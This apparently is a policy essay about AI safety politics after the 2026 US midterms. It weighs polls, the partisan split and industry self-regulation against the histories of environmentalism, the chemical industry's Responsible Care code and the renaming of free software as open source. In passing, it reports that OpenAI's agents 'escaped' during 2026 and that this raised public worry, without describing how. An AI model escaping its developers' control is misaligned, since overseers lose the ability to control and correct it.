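Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argued that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

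Transformer also found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results may not mean that voters rejected the campaign against effective altruism. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. These subjects have little to do with EA, although messages about jobs and children did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

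Concern about human extinction was unlikely to decide many votes. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a summer poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI. OpenAI's agents escaped after the poll, so AI may have mattered more to voters by November, but its importance would have had to rise a lot to decide many votes.

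A campaign group's record of wins is also a poor measure of its influence. A group that backs ten candidates who each have a 90 per cent chance of winning should expect nine victories, and a group that backs ten who each have a 50 per cent chance should expect five, even if neither group changes any votes. In a year when Democrats did unusually well, a group that had backed more of them would look successful whatever it said about AI. Measuring the groups' effect would require comparing each result with a forecast made before they spent any money on the race.

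### Why the attacks may still have worked

The polls of September 2026 look even worse for the administration than the election does. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. This included 17 per cent who thought it almost certain, 20 per cent who called the risk significant and 26 per cent who called it moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) adds that 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent to continue it. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

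Forlini cites the 63 per cent as a sign that fear of AI had grown since the administration began its campaign, but the poll's dates don't support this. Public First, a London polling company with no connection to the American group of the same name, conducted the poll between 13 and 15 September. Trump called the danger a hoax on the 14th, and many respondents must have answered before they had heard him say so. The poll is better evidence of what people thought just before the attacks.

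Later polls avoid that problem, but they can't show whether the attacks failed, because they don't measure how strong support for safety standards would have been without them. The Quinnipiac University Poll, released on 30 September, found overwhelming support for independent safety standards, even if they slowed AI down. But suppose the escaped agents and the executives' warnings raised the share of worried Americans by 12 percentage points, and the attacks lowered it by 4. Pollsters would find a rise of 8 points, and commentators would write that the attacks had backfired, even though they had reduced worry.

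The attacks also don't seem to have reached many people. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports a survey from 1 to 5 October, about a week after the memo came out. It found that 83 per cent of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, whom Trump's allies had chosen as the face of the danger. Another 12 per cent disliked him and 6 per cent liked him. If most people never heard the attacks, their opinions can't show that the attacks were unpersuasive.

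And the public may not have been the main audience, since the memo's author was writing for Trump. If the aim was to keep him and Republicans in Congress from supporting binding rules, the administration got what it wanted in September, an accord that companies enforce on themselves. But Trump would probably have preferred self-regulation anyway, given his fear of losing to China, so this success doesn't show that the attacks worked either. Better evidence would come from Republicans who had already supported a safety bill. If sponsors of the July bills withdraw and say in private that they can't defend a link to EA, the label will have done damage even if national polls hardly move.

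### Whether concern is splitting by party

The attacks could do lasting harm to safety ideas by politicising them, which means making people divide over them along party lines. This could happen even if the attacks never made EA famous, because Republicans would only have to notice that their president thought the danger was made up.

Early in 2026 there was little sign of a partisan divide over AI. Between February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no partisan difference in how risky people thought AI was for society. By late September the gaps between the parties looked much larger, for example in a poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing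 too fast* (Labow, 2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
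| Labow | 24–28 September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The polls in the table asked different questions, so the increase in the gap between the parties from 1 point to more than 20 in about two months may not reflect a change in opinion. The Wisconsin question set a low bar, which about 85 per cent of both parties met, leaving little room for a difference to appear. Democrats may already have been more intensely worried than Republicans in July. If half of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans had called the risks very serious then, the answers in the first row could still have been the same.

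The Politico poll also found a 10-point gap when the campaign had barely started. If about 700 respondents had voted for each candidate, chance could move that gap by about 5 points either way, so it was probably real. Part of the division therefore probably came before the attacks on EA.

Only Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked the same question several times. It subtracted the share of people with an unfavourable view of AI from the share with a favourable one:

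| | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| All Americans | | −9 | +1 |

Republicans turned against AI and then came back to it within weeks, around the time that Trump called the danger a hoax and met the executives. Their net view of AI improved by 16 points, compared with 10 points for the whole sample. If Republicans made up two-fifths of the sample, everyone else's net view improved by only about 6 points, (10 − 0.4 × 16) / 0.6. This fits with Republicans following their president, but the samples were probably small. With 400 Republicans in each poll, the true change among them could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 and 29 points. Views could also have recovered because the scare faded from the news, and Republicans had further to return because they had liked AI more to begin with. People who view AI favourably can also want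 strict rules for it.

So far the parties differ more over how fast AI should advance than over whether people should control it. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought keeping AI under human control should be a very important government priority. Even among Trump voters in the Politico poll, 44 per cent wanted a pause.

Neither party has won most voters' trust on AI yet. In Navigator Research's survey, 32 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 23 per cent trusted Trump and the Republicans more, and 44 per cent trusted neither or weren't sure. Only 20 per cent trusted neither or weren't sure on immigration. Voters who haven't decided which party to believe about AI can still be influenced by either one, and both parties will have many chances to influence them after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

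## Environmentalism in companies and party politics

Americans once agreed across party lines about the environment, much as they did about AI in early 2026. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to none, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the same year. By 2024, climate change divided the parties more than any of the other nine causes in the Pulse survey. Over the same half-century, chemical companies went from denouncing environmentalists to appointing environmental vice-presidents and publishing annual reports on their pollution. Environmental ideas became routine in companies but more divisive in politics, and the same could happen to AI safety.

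### How chemical companies stopped resisting

In June 1962 Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* warned that the pesticide DDT was persisting in the food chain and endangering all living things. The next month the trade magazine *Chemical Week* called opponents of chemical pesticides "a motley lot" that included "cultists", according to the textbook chapter *History*. On the same page, the magazine also made the serious argument that pest control requires weighing risks against benefits. In 2026, critics of AI safety were combining insults and arguments in the same way.

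Hoffman (1999), in *Institutional Evolution and Change*, followed the industry from 1960 to 1993 through 2,358 articles on the environment in *Chemical Week* and 3,572 federal court cases. He found four stages:

| Years | Events that drew attention | New pressure on companies | How *Chemical Week* treated the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–70 | *Silent Spring*; mass deaths of fish in the Mississippi | Public criticism, but hardly any lawsuits | A problem for engineers: 55% of articles were about technology |
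| 1971–82 | The first Earth Day; the creation of the EPA | Federal regulation | Compliance with the law: 55% were about regulation and enforcement |
| 1983–88 | The dismissal of the head of the EPA | Lawsuits by environmental groups against companies | A social duty that went beyond the law |
| 1989–93 | The Bhopal disaster; the ozone hole; the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | Lawsuits involving insurers and between companies | Part of running a business: 28% were about management |

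Law contributed most at the start. In the 1960s *Chemical Week* was confident that engineers would solve the problem by themselves, and in May 1970 it promised a non-polluting car by 1975. Then the EPA began to enforce rules, taking as many as 2,500 administrative actions a year against companies by 1976. The magazine had hoped for a sane set of common standards, but by 1975 it was warning that one more law would make the agency a "chemical czar". Companies filed about 29 lawsuits a year, nearly all against the EPA, but they also had to comply. By 1992 nearly 10 per cent of the chemical industry's capital spending went to environmental compliance, compared with under 2 per cent for industry on average.

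President Reagan tried to reverse this. His first head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, cut the agency's budget and staff and offered companies a partnership, but a public backlash forced her out in 1983. Environmental groups more than doubled their lawsuits and filed a third of them directly against companies, which they had rarely sued before. Hoffman quotes a later judgement that Gorsuch "reinvented the environmental movement by [her] contempt for it". The Trump administration's attacks could help AI safety in a similar way, but AI safety groups have far fewer laws to sue under and far fewer lawyers to bring cases than environmental groups had then.

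Liability then made pollution expensive even for companies that obeyed the EPA. The Superfund law made companies pay to clean up old waste sites, and they began to sue one another over who owed what. These lawsuits rose from 2 in 1987 to about 14 a year by the early 1990s. In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Insurers cut back their cover for pollution, and average premiums rose to as much as eleven times their 1982 level. Insurers could charge careless companies more without caring about the environment themselves, so managers now faced environmental demands from people with no link to the movement.

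Companies' preferred explanation for their environmental measures was cost savings. In 1990 *Chemical Week* declared, "Green line equals bottom line". Some savings were real. The chemical company Dow worked with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to cut toxic emissions by 37 per cent, and saved $5.6 million a year. But according to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the group approached 65 other firms and none agreed to a similar project. Managers evidently passed up some of the savings that environmentalists pointed out to them.

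Many of the savings also depended on the law. Suppose a company can prevent a tonne of waste for $300 or dump it for $100. Prevention costs $200 more. If new rules and the risk of a lawsuit raise the cost of dumping to $400, prevention saves $100, and the manager can truthfully call it good business. Hoffman similarly argues that talk of gains for both profit and nature made sense only after 1988. For AI companies, the equivalent would be liability laws that made an untested model more expensive to release than a tested one.

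Oil companies went through a related change, and *From Heresy to Dogma* (Hoffman, 2001) attributes the changes in both industries to market, social and political pressures. But learning to manage pollution at a refinery didn't commit an oil company to accepting limits on selling oil. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, the year the chemical industry adopted its environmental code, and used it to lobby against cuts in greenhouse gases. An AI company could likewise run a good safety team and still fight any law that might delay its products.

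Hoffman acknowledges that he can't prove the events caused the changes that followed them, and that court cases leave out investors, journalists and others who put pressure on companies without suing. A trade magazine shows how an industry talks, but not whether its companies pollute less. The chemical industry's own code gave researchers an unusually good chance to find out whether companies did.

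### What Responsible Care achieved

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. People who didn't live near a plant rarely distinguished one company from another, so Union Carbide's disaster damaged the reputation of them all. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

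The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. They required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

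King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They could do this because a law passed after Bhopal made companies publicly report their toxic chemical releases each year. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

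Members of the programme polluted more than comparable firms, and they improved no faster after joining. Some tests suggested that they improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. In the firm-level estimates, the annual rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points for non-members after the programme began, and by 1.7 points for members.

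King and Lenox favour the explanation that a code without penalties attracts dirty firms, which can improve their reputations by joining without spending money on getting cleaner. Outsiders then find it harder to tell clean firms from dirty ones. King and Lenox concede that members may have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants and methods designed to account for which firms chose to join. They estimate that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. Pollution across their sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so this would have cancelled nearly four years of progress.

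The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) gives a main estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A likely reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If AI companies are similar, voluntary codes should do more to prevent failures that embarrass the developer than to reduce dangers to outsiders.

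Responsible Care also appears to have protected the industry's reputation, which was one of its purposes. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one firm harmed other chemical firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. A code can therefore benefit the companies that wrote it while doing little for the people who live near their plants.

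An industry representative told the student newspaper at Lenox's university that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that it had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

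Perhaps the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution rather than how much it emitted. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a safety framework and a risk committee without checking whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The value of the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 depends on which of these things the auditors check.

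Self-regulation has worked better with a regulator behind it. King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. The institute has twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown, the highest degree of uptake. Andrew King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on clear and impartial checks, and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

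The voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 looks more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, than the nuclear industry's, because no regulator enforces it. The companies may keep their promises anyway, especially those whose founders believe in them. But Responsible Care's members also signed up to sensible principles, and anyone who judged them by their language in 1996 would have been badly misled.

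### How climate change became a party question

The parties agreed on the environment even when environmentalists were abrasive. At a New York rally before the first Earth Day in April 1970, students called the representatives of twelve leading companies the "handmaidens of Satan". Five months later, the Senate passed the Clean Air Act without a vote against it. The movement's abrasive image therefore can't by itself explain why the parties later split over the environment, though it may have put off many conservatives.

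Organised opposition from industry explains the timing better. Reducing a chemical plant's pollution raises the cost of making chemicals, but stopping climate change means burning much less coal, oil and gas, which threatens the main products of several very large industries. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace much of the public doubt about climate science to a small group of scientists who worked with industry and conservative think tanks and had earlier cast doubt on the dangers of tobacco. But industry lobbied both parties, and in July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that would harm the US economy or set no limits for developing countries. So lobbying alone doesn't explain why Republican voters became so much more doubtful than Democratic ones.

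Party leaders are probably the missing part of the explanation. Reagan had already made environmental regulation an example of excessive government. Al Gore, a Democratic vice-president who ran for president in 2000, then became the world's best-known campaigner on climate change. Republicans could now tell which side their opponents were on without having a view on the science. Cohen's students reacted to welfare plans in much the same way. Solution aversion would have strengthened the effect, since the usual remedies were taxes and regulation. The sequence of events fits this account but doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and leaders may also have been following voters and donors.

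Once people have taken sides, they can interpret even a carefully worded scientific report differently. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, used "very likely" to mean a probability above 90 per cent. The review *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* describes a study in which 556 Americans interpreted sentences from the report. On average they took "very likely" to mean about 62 per cent, and political conservatives took it to mean about 50 per cent. People who warn about AI often give probabilities too, and their listeners may take the numbers or phrases to mean something weaker than intended.

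By 2018, 89 per cent of Democrats but 35 per cent of Republicans agreed that people were causing climate change. In the first wave of its Pulse survey in 2024, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to rate the importance of various causes. Democrats gave climate change an average of 8.7 and Republicans 5.8. Both gave cancer research about 9, and they hardly differed on AI risk either.

There is no equally good comparison for 2026. The 24-point gap that YouGov found in September came from a different question, but it suggests that AI may no longer resemble cancer research. If so, AI has changed quickly compared with environmentalism, where the Senate's unanimous votes on clean air and the climate treaty were 27 years apart.

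The causes of the climate divide now have counterparts in AI. An industry stands to lose a great deal from strict rules, a president has called the danger a hoax, and some of the proposed remedies would expand the government's powers. Unlike climate action, however, AI safety has not yet become a Democratic cause. Laws would be harder to pass if Democratic leaders stayed silent, but a prominent Democratic campaign for AI safety could reduce Republican support for it, as Gore's perhaps did for climate action. Joint sponsorship, as with the AI Kill Switch Act, avoids signaling to voters that the cause belongs to one party.

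### A green label on a light bulb

Environmental researchers have tested several remedies that people now suggest for AI safety, such as dropping a label or choosing a different messenger. Their experiments concern recycling, energy and protest, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but they are more extensive than any research so far on the name "effective altruism".

Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick (2013), in *Political ideology affects energy-efficiency attitudes and choices*, surveyed 657 Americans and found that the more conservative people were, the less they favoured investing in energy-efficient technology, mainly because they placed less value on reducing carbon emissions. The researchers then gave 210 people money to spend on a light bulb, and told all of them that the efficient one would save energy and last longer. For only some of them, the efficient bulb carried a label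 about protecting the environment. When it cost more than the ordinary bulb, conservatives were less likely to buy it with the label than without. When both cost the same, almost everyone chose the efficient one.

This pattern is similar to the one suggested for AI safety, in which opponents use the EA label against costly rules. The environmental label visibly discouraged buyers only when the bulb cost more than its rival. Richard Larrick, one of the researchers, concluded that different groups may need different messages, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Environmental Labels May Discourage Conservatives from Buying Energy-Efficient Products*.

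The result may not extend far beyond light bulbs. A later study of food labels, *Which Consumers Change Their Food Choices in Response to Carbon Footprint Labels?*, described the bulb experiment as the only one to have tested how political ideology affects people's response to such labels when they make real purchases. Light bulbs were an unusually political product at the time. The Republican congresswoman Michele Bachmann had campaigned against efficient bulbs and treated "sustainability" as a step towards an oppressive state, according to Grist's *Why do conservatives like to waste energy?* Conservatives who refused the labelled bulb may have been thinking of that dispute.

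Howard Kunreuther, who worked on the bulb experiment, later co-wrote a larger study that found no such backlash. In *Planet or pocketbook?*, Forster, Kunreuther and Weber (2021) asked 1,436 American homeowners to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to insulate and seal their homes in the next three years. Everyone read about the financial benefits. One group also read that the improvements would reduce climate change, and another that they would cut air pollution and dependence on foreign fuel and show "stewardship of our country".

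| Added message | Change among liberals | Change among conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +0.46 | +0.03 |
| Stewardship and energy independence | +0.54 | +0.46 |

The climate message didn't noticeably put conservatives off, even those who doubted that people were changing the climate. But the study split 516 conservatives across its groups, so it could have missed a fall of up to about 0.3 points (0.03 − 1.96 × 0.19 ≈ −0.34). The difference between liberals' and conservatives' responses wasn't statistically significant, and people who say they will insulate a house may not do it. Forster and colleagues suggest that people who see several reasons pay attention to the ones they like and ignore the rest. An official who hears that a test protects soldiers and also helps future generations might do the same, unless an opponent keeps bringing up the second reason.

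The stewardship message is closer to what the British and American governments did when they replaced "safety" with "security" and "standards". It left the practice unchanged and gave conservatives their own reason to support it. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be national security, which also appealed to Trump voters in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

### Recasting the moral argument

In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer examined why conservatives were less moved by environmental appeals. They found that newspaper articles and public-service advertisements mostly described the environment as something that people harm and should care for, and that liberals hold this moral concern more deeply than conservatives do. They then tested an appeal to purity, a value that conservatives tend to hold more strongly, by having 308 people read one of three messages. The purity message described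 how polluted the environment had become and how important it was to clean it, with pictures such as a person drinking dirty water. Another message emphasised the destruction of nature, and the third was on an unrelated subject.

After reading the purity message, liberals and conservatives differed very little in their environmental attitudes. The result is striking, but the experiment was small, with about 100 people per message, and it measured attitudes shortly after people had read a page of text. Forster and colleagues' result with the stewardship message supports the general idea, but their study isn't a replication because it used a different value, audience and outcome. Neither study shows that new moral language can undo years of messages from party leaders.

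Recasting an AI safety argument for a new audience means changing the argument as well as the words, and it works best when the speaker believes the new version too. A warning about "suffering across the long-term future" appeals to care for distant people, and few conservatives in Washington are likely to respond to it. A conservative official might respond instead to the argument that Americans, through their elected government, should remain in charge of their own country. This is an honest argument for testing whether people can still control a model. It would be less honest from someone whose main worry is the welfare of future digital minds, and opponents who discovered this could easily use it against them.

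### When activists put people off

In five studies reported in *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, Bashir, Lockwood, Chasteen and colleagues (2013) found that people held negative stereotypes of environmentalists and feminists, and that these stereotypes made them less willing to associate with activists or adopt the behaviour that activists promoted. In one comparison, people were less motivated to behave in environmentally friendly ways when a "typical" environmentalist recommended it than when an "atypical" one did, or a person whom the researchers left undefined, according to Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*.

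This result is closer to the problem in the White House than the light-bulb experiment is. The official who called Dario Amodei "a little too weird" was objecting to Amodei himself, and renaming a policy would not have changed how Trump saw him. If the result applies to AI, an adviser whom nobody associates with any movement might do as well as one who is the opposite of an effective altruist.

But activists aren't always a handicap. Later research described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) found that stereotypes of activists vary and can be positive. Many of the people who care most about a cause are the only ones willing to work on it for years without recognition. The environmental movement included plenty of typical environmentalists when it won its laws in the early 1970s. Bashir and colleagues measured people's willingness to follow an individual's advice,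 which is a poor guide to what a mass movement can achieve by voting, suing and protesting.

### Whether radicals help moderates

A movement can also gain from unpopular members if they make the others look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, and also read about a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people saw the first group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

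Other studies partly support this. After the protest group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022, greater awareness of the group was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran experiments using invented newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable catering at a university (485 participants) and an American campaign against fracking (455). A radical group increased support for the moderates in the British experiment but not in the American one, where it reduced support for the radicals instead.

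Radicals can also damage the cause as a whole. Feinberg, Willer and a colleague ran six experiments on extreme protests, such as blocking highways and vandalising property (*Activist's Dilemma*). Participants supported a movement less when it used such tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. The two sets of results are compatible because a moderate group may gain by comparison if people can tell it from a radical one, but all the groups lose support if people see them as one movement.

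AI safety's best-known radicals, such as Yudkowsky, make radical predictions and want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, but they mostly argue for this in books and interviews. Judging by Simpson and colleagues' results, radical demands without radical tactics should do little to make moderate groups more attractive. The violent attack that AI safety groups condemned in 2026 was a radical tactic, but the groups could benefit from the contrast only if the public knew they had nothing to do with it. The White House memo encouraged the opposite impression by treating the movement and Anthropic as a single network. An official who accepts that view is unlikely to reward a moderate researcher for being less extreme than her supposed allies.

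### A mass movement outside industry, and a small one partly inside it

Twenty million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, while about 2,000 people responded to the EA Survey in 2024. Environmentalists could threaten to vote politicians out, whereas effective altruists have had to rely on expertise, money and access. In polls, most Americans say they want rules for AI, but few of them belong to an organisation that will tell them how their senator voted. Politicians in Washington can therefore ignore AI safety more easily than they could environmental protection, at least until the wider public organises.

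Environmental groups also pressed the chemical industry from outside. They did not make pesticides, so nobody could plausibly accuse them of attacking DDT to increase their own sales. Effective altruists have invested in AI companies and work for them, which exposes them to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and Williams's complaint that they are too close to the industry.

Being inside AI companies has given safety advocates one large advantage, which is speed. The chemical industry adopted its code almost five years after the Bhopal leak, and few environmentalists had been in a position to persuade Union Carbide to change its plant beforehand. Anthropic published its first safety framework before any AI accident on a remotely comparable scale, and OpenAI followed within months. If AI companies have only a few years before their models become very dangerous, imperfect practices adopted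 early may be worth more than better ones adopted after a disaster.

The parallel is strongest on the need for outside checks on companies. King and Lenox could show the failings of Responsible Care because the law required figures for every large plant, which covered the years before and after it joined. They wrote that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries, and this is still true of AI. State laws now require reports of serious incidents, but no law makes developers publish comparable test results for every model, year after year. Without those results, a researcher in 2036 will have to rely on the companies' own claims to judge whether those that signed the 2026 accord became any safer than those that didn't.

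## Free software and nanotechnology: separating an idea from its first advocates

Environmentalists kept their name while chemical companies took up some of their ideas. In two other cases, an idea or its name spread far beyond the people who first promoted it. In 1998, part of the free software movement began calling the same programs "open source" so that businesses would accept them. In nanotechnology, scientists and officials instead kept the futurists' word and applied it to different research. Christine Peterson was involved in both cases. She proposed the term "open source" while running the Foresight Institute, the futurists' main organisation.

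### The moral case and the business case

Richard Stallman began campaigning for free software in 1983. By "free" he means liberty, not price. A program is free if its users may run it, study and change it, and pass on copies with or without their changes. To change a program they need its source code, the readable instructions that programmers write, and software companies usually kept theirs secret. In 1984 he started work on a free operating system, GNU. He also designed a licence for it, the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who passes on the program to give the next user the same freedoms.

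In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman calls non-free software "a social problem" and says the solution is to stop using it. An executive whose company sold such software would have to conclude, if she agreed, that the company was wronging its customers.

In 1997 another programmer, Eric Raymond, gave executives a practical reason to share source code instead of a moral one. Volunteers had built Linux, the core of a free operating system, and it worked very well despite the size of the project. Under Brooks's Law, a well-known rule in software engineering, the work done grows with the number of programmers, but complexity and errors grow with the square of that number, because any two programmers may have to coordinate. A thousand programmers form 499,500 pairs. Raymond described the habits that made such a large project possible and argued that these habits produced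 better software.

On 22 January 1998 Netscape, whose web browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced that it would publish the browser's source code. Its chief executive, Jim Barksdale, called Raymond's work a "fundamental inspiration".

### Two accounts of the new name

Raymond worried that if Netscape's gamble failed, business would ignore programmers like him for another decade. In *The Revenge of the Hackers*, Raymond (1999) recalls that he and his allies decided the name "free software" had done their movement great damage. People confused it with software that costs nothing and, worse, managers associated it with "hostility to intellectual property rights, communism" and similar ideas. Raymond knew that this was unfair to Stallman's organisation, the Free Software Foundation (FSF), but concluded that the "FSF's actual position didn't matter" and only the stereotype did. People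 who want AI safety to drop its ties to effective altruism reason in much the same way.

Peterson remembers a different reason for replacing the old name. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, written in 2006 and published in 2018, she says the problem was confusion over price, not politics. She writes that "No political issues were raised" at Foresight's meetings on computer security, where she and others discussed the need for a new term. She had little standing among programmers, so an ally, Todd Anderson, tried out her term at a strategy meeting in early February by using it while talking about something else. A few minutes later another person used it too, apparently without noticing.

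The two accounts have different implications for AI safety. If the old name was merely confusing, the case is a poor guide to what happens when people drop a name that others dislike. Both accounts can be true, though, because Peterson and Raymond may have wanted the same term for different reasons. A comment under her article, evidently by Raymond, endorses her account and adds that he liked the term because it was "ideologically neutral". He had said little about marketing at the time because programmers distrusted the word "marketing".

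The Open Source Initiative, which Raymond and Bruce Perens founded that month, agrees with Raymond about the motive. In its official history, the Open Source Initiative (2006) says that the people at the meeting wanted to distinguish their approach from the "philosophically- and politically-focused label" of free software. In an earlier version, which Moen (2008) quotes in *DRAFT FAQ*, it said more bluntly that they had decided to "dump the moralizing and confrontational attitude".

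### How much the name achieved

The campaigners changed their audience as well as their vocabulary. Engineers had spent years trying to persuade their bosses with little success, so Raymond went directly to the executives of America's 500 largest companies, and to the newspapers they read, and talked about reliability, cost and features. In May 1998 Corel announced a computer that ran Linux, and in July the database companies Oracle and Informix committed to it. Free and open source software is now "the backbone of modern information technology", according to Producing OSS's *Introduction*, and runs on phones, cars and most of the servers behind the internet.

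However, Netscape, the company that mattered most to the campaign, accepted the idea while people still called it free software, because it was desperate and had been given a practical argument. After February, executives heard the new name, the practical argument and the news about Netscape together, while Linux kept improving, so nobody can now say how much the name contributed. A reader who commented on Peterson's article remembers people scoffing at his Free Software Foundation T-shirt in the early 1990s, but this is only an anecdote.

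The term "open source" let people talk easily about open source projects and business models, as the Open Source Initiative points out in *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?* That probably helped too, though more modestly. The word "alignment" did something similar for safety researchers.

The campaigners also gave the new name a definite meaning. Perens had already drafted guidelines that Debian, a group of volunteers who produce a version of Linux, used to decide which programs were free. He and his colleagues removed the references to Debian and published the result as the Open Source Definition. A company that wanted the Initiative's approval needed a licence that met this definition. The Initiative promised in its old list of questions and answers, quoted in Digital Citizen's *Why can't free software and open source advocates just get along?*, that "The winning substance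 has not changed". Stallman largely agrees, since he accepts that the two terms cover almost the same programs.

### What Stallman thinks the new name lost

Stallman concedes that the open source approach "has proved effective, in its own terms", and that some silence about ethics can be useful when dealing with business. But he objects that people who come for reliable software will leave when a company offers them something more reliable. Only people who value freedom for its own sake have a reason to refuse, and people don't learn to value it that way from "open source".

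Stallman's best example is the locked device. Many Android products run Linux, whose source code anyone may read and change. But some of them check each program for the manufacturer's digital signature and won't properly run a version the owner has altered. The owner can't control her phone even though the code meets the Open Source Definition. Stallman's foundation wrote version 3 of its licence to forbid such locks, but Linux stayed with version 2.

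This example shows that the practical and moral arguments can lead to different results. It is weaker evidence that the name made the difference, since the programmers behind Linux may have cared less about locked devices whatever anyone called their work. Perens came to share some of Stallman's worry. According to Techrights (2020), a website very hostile to the open source campaign, he resigned from the Open Source Initiative after a year, saying that free software had been "overshadowed".

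Some evidence points the other way. Stallman mentions a survey by Lakhani and Wolf in which a considerable fraction of developers on SourceForge, a site that didn't promote his ethical view, were motivated by the belief that software should be free. The two camps also still work together. Hall reports in *OSI's Simon Phipps on Open Source's Past and Future* that in 2017 the Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative were among the groups that persuaded Facebook to change the licence of React, a widely used programming tool.

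The new name may even have increased the number of people who care about software freedom while reducing their share of users. Suppose that under the old name the software would have had a million users, and 20 per cent, or 200,000, would have come to value freedom. If the new name brought in 50 million users and only 1 per cent came to value freedom, that would be 500,000 people. Stallman could reply that the share matters more, because he fears a community in which "the love of freedom comes to seem like an eccentricity". He would be right about decisions that a community makes by majority or by custom, but the number of people who value freedom matters more for writing free programs and challenging bad licences.

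### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

K. Eric Drexler was a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Drexler expected them to bring abundance, much longer lives and the settlement of space.

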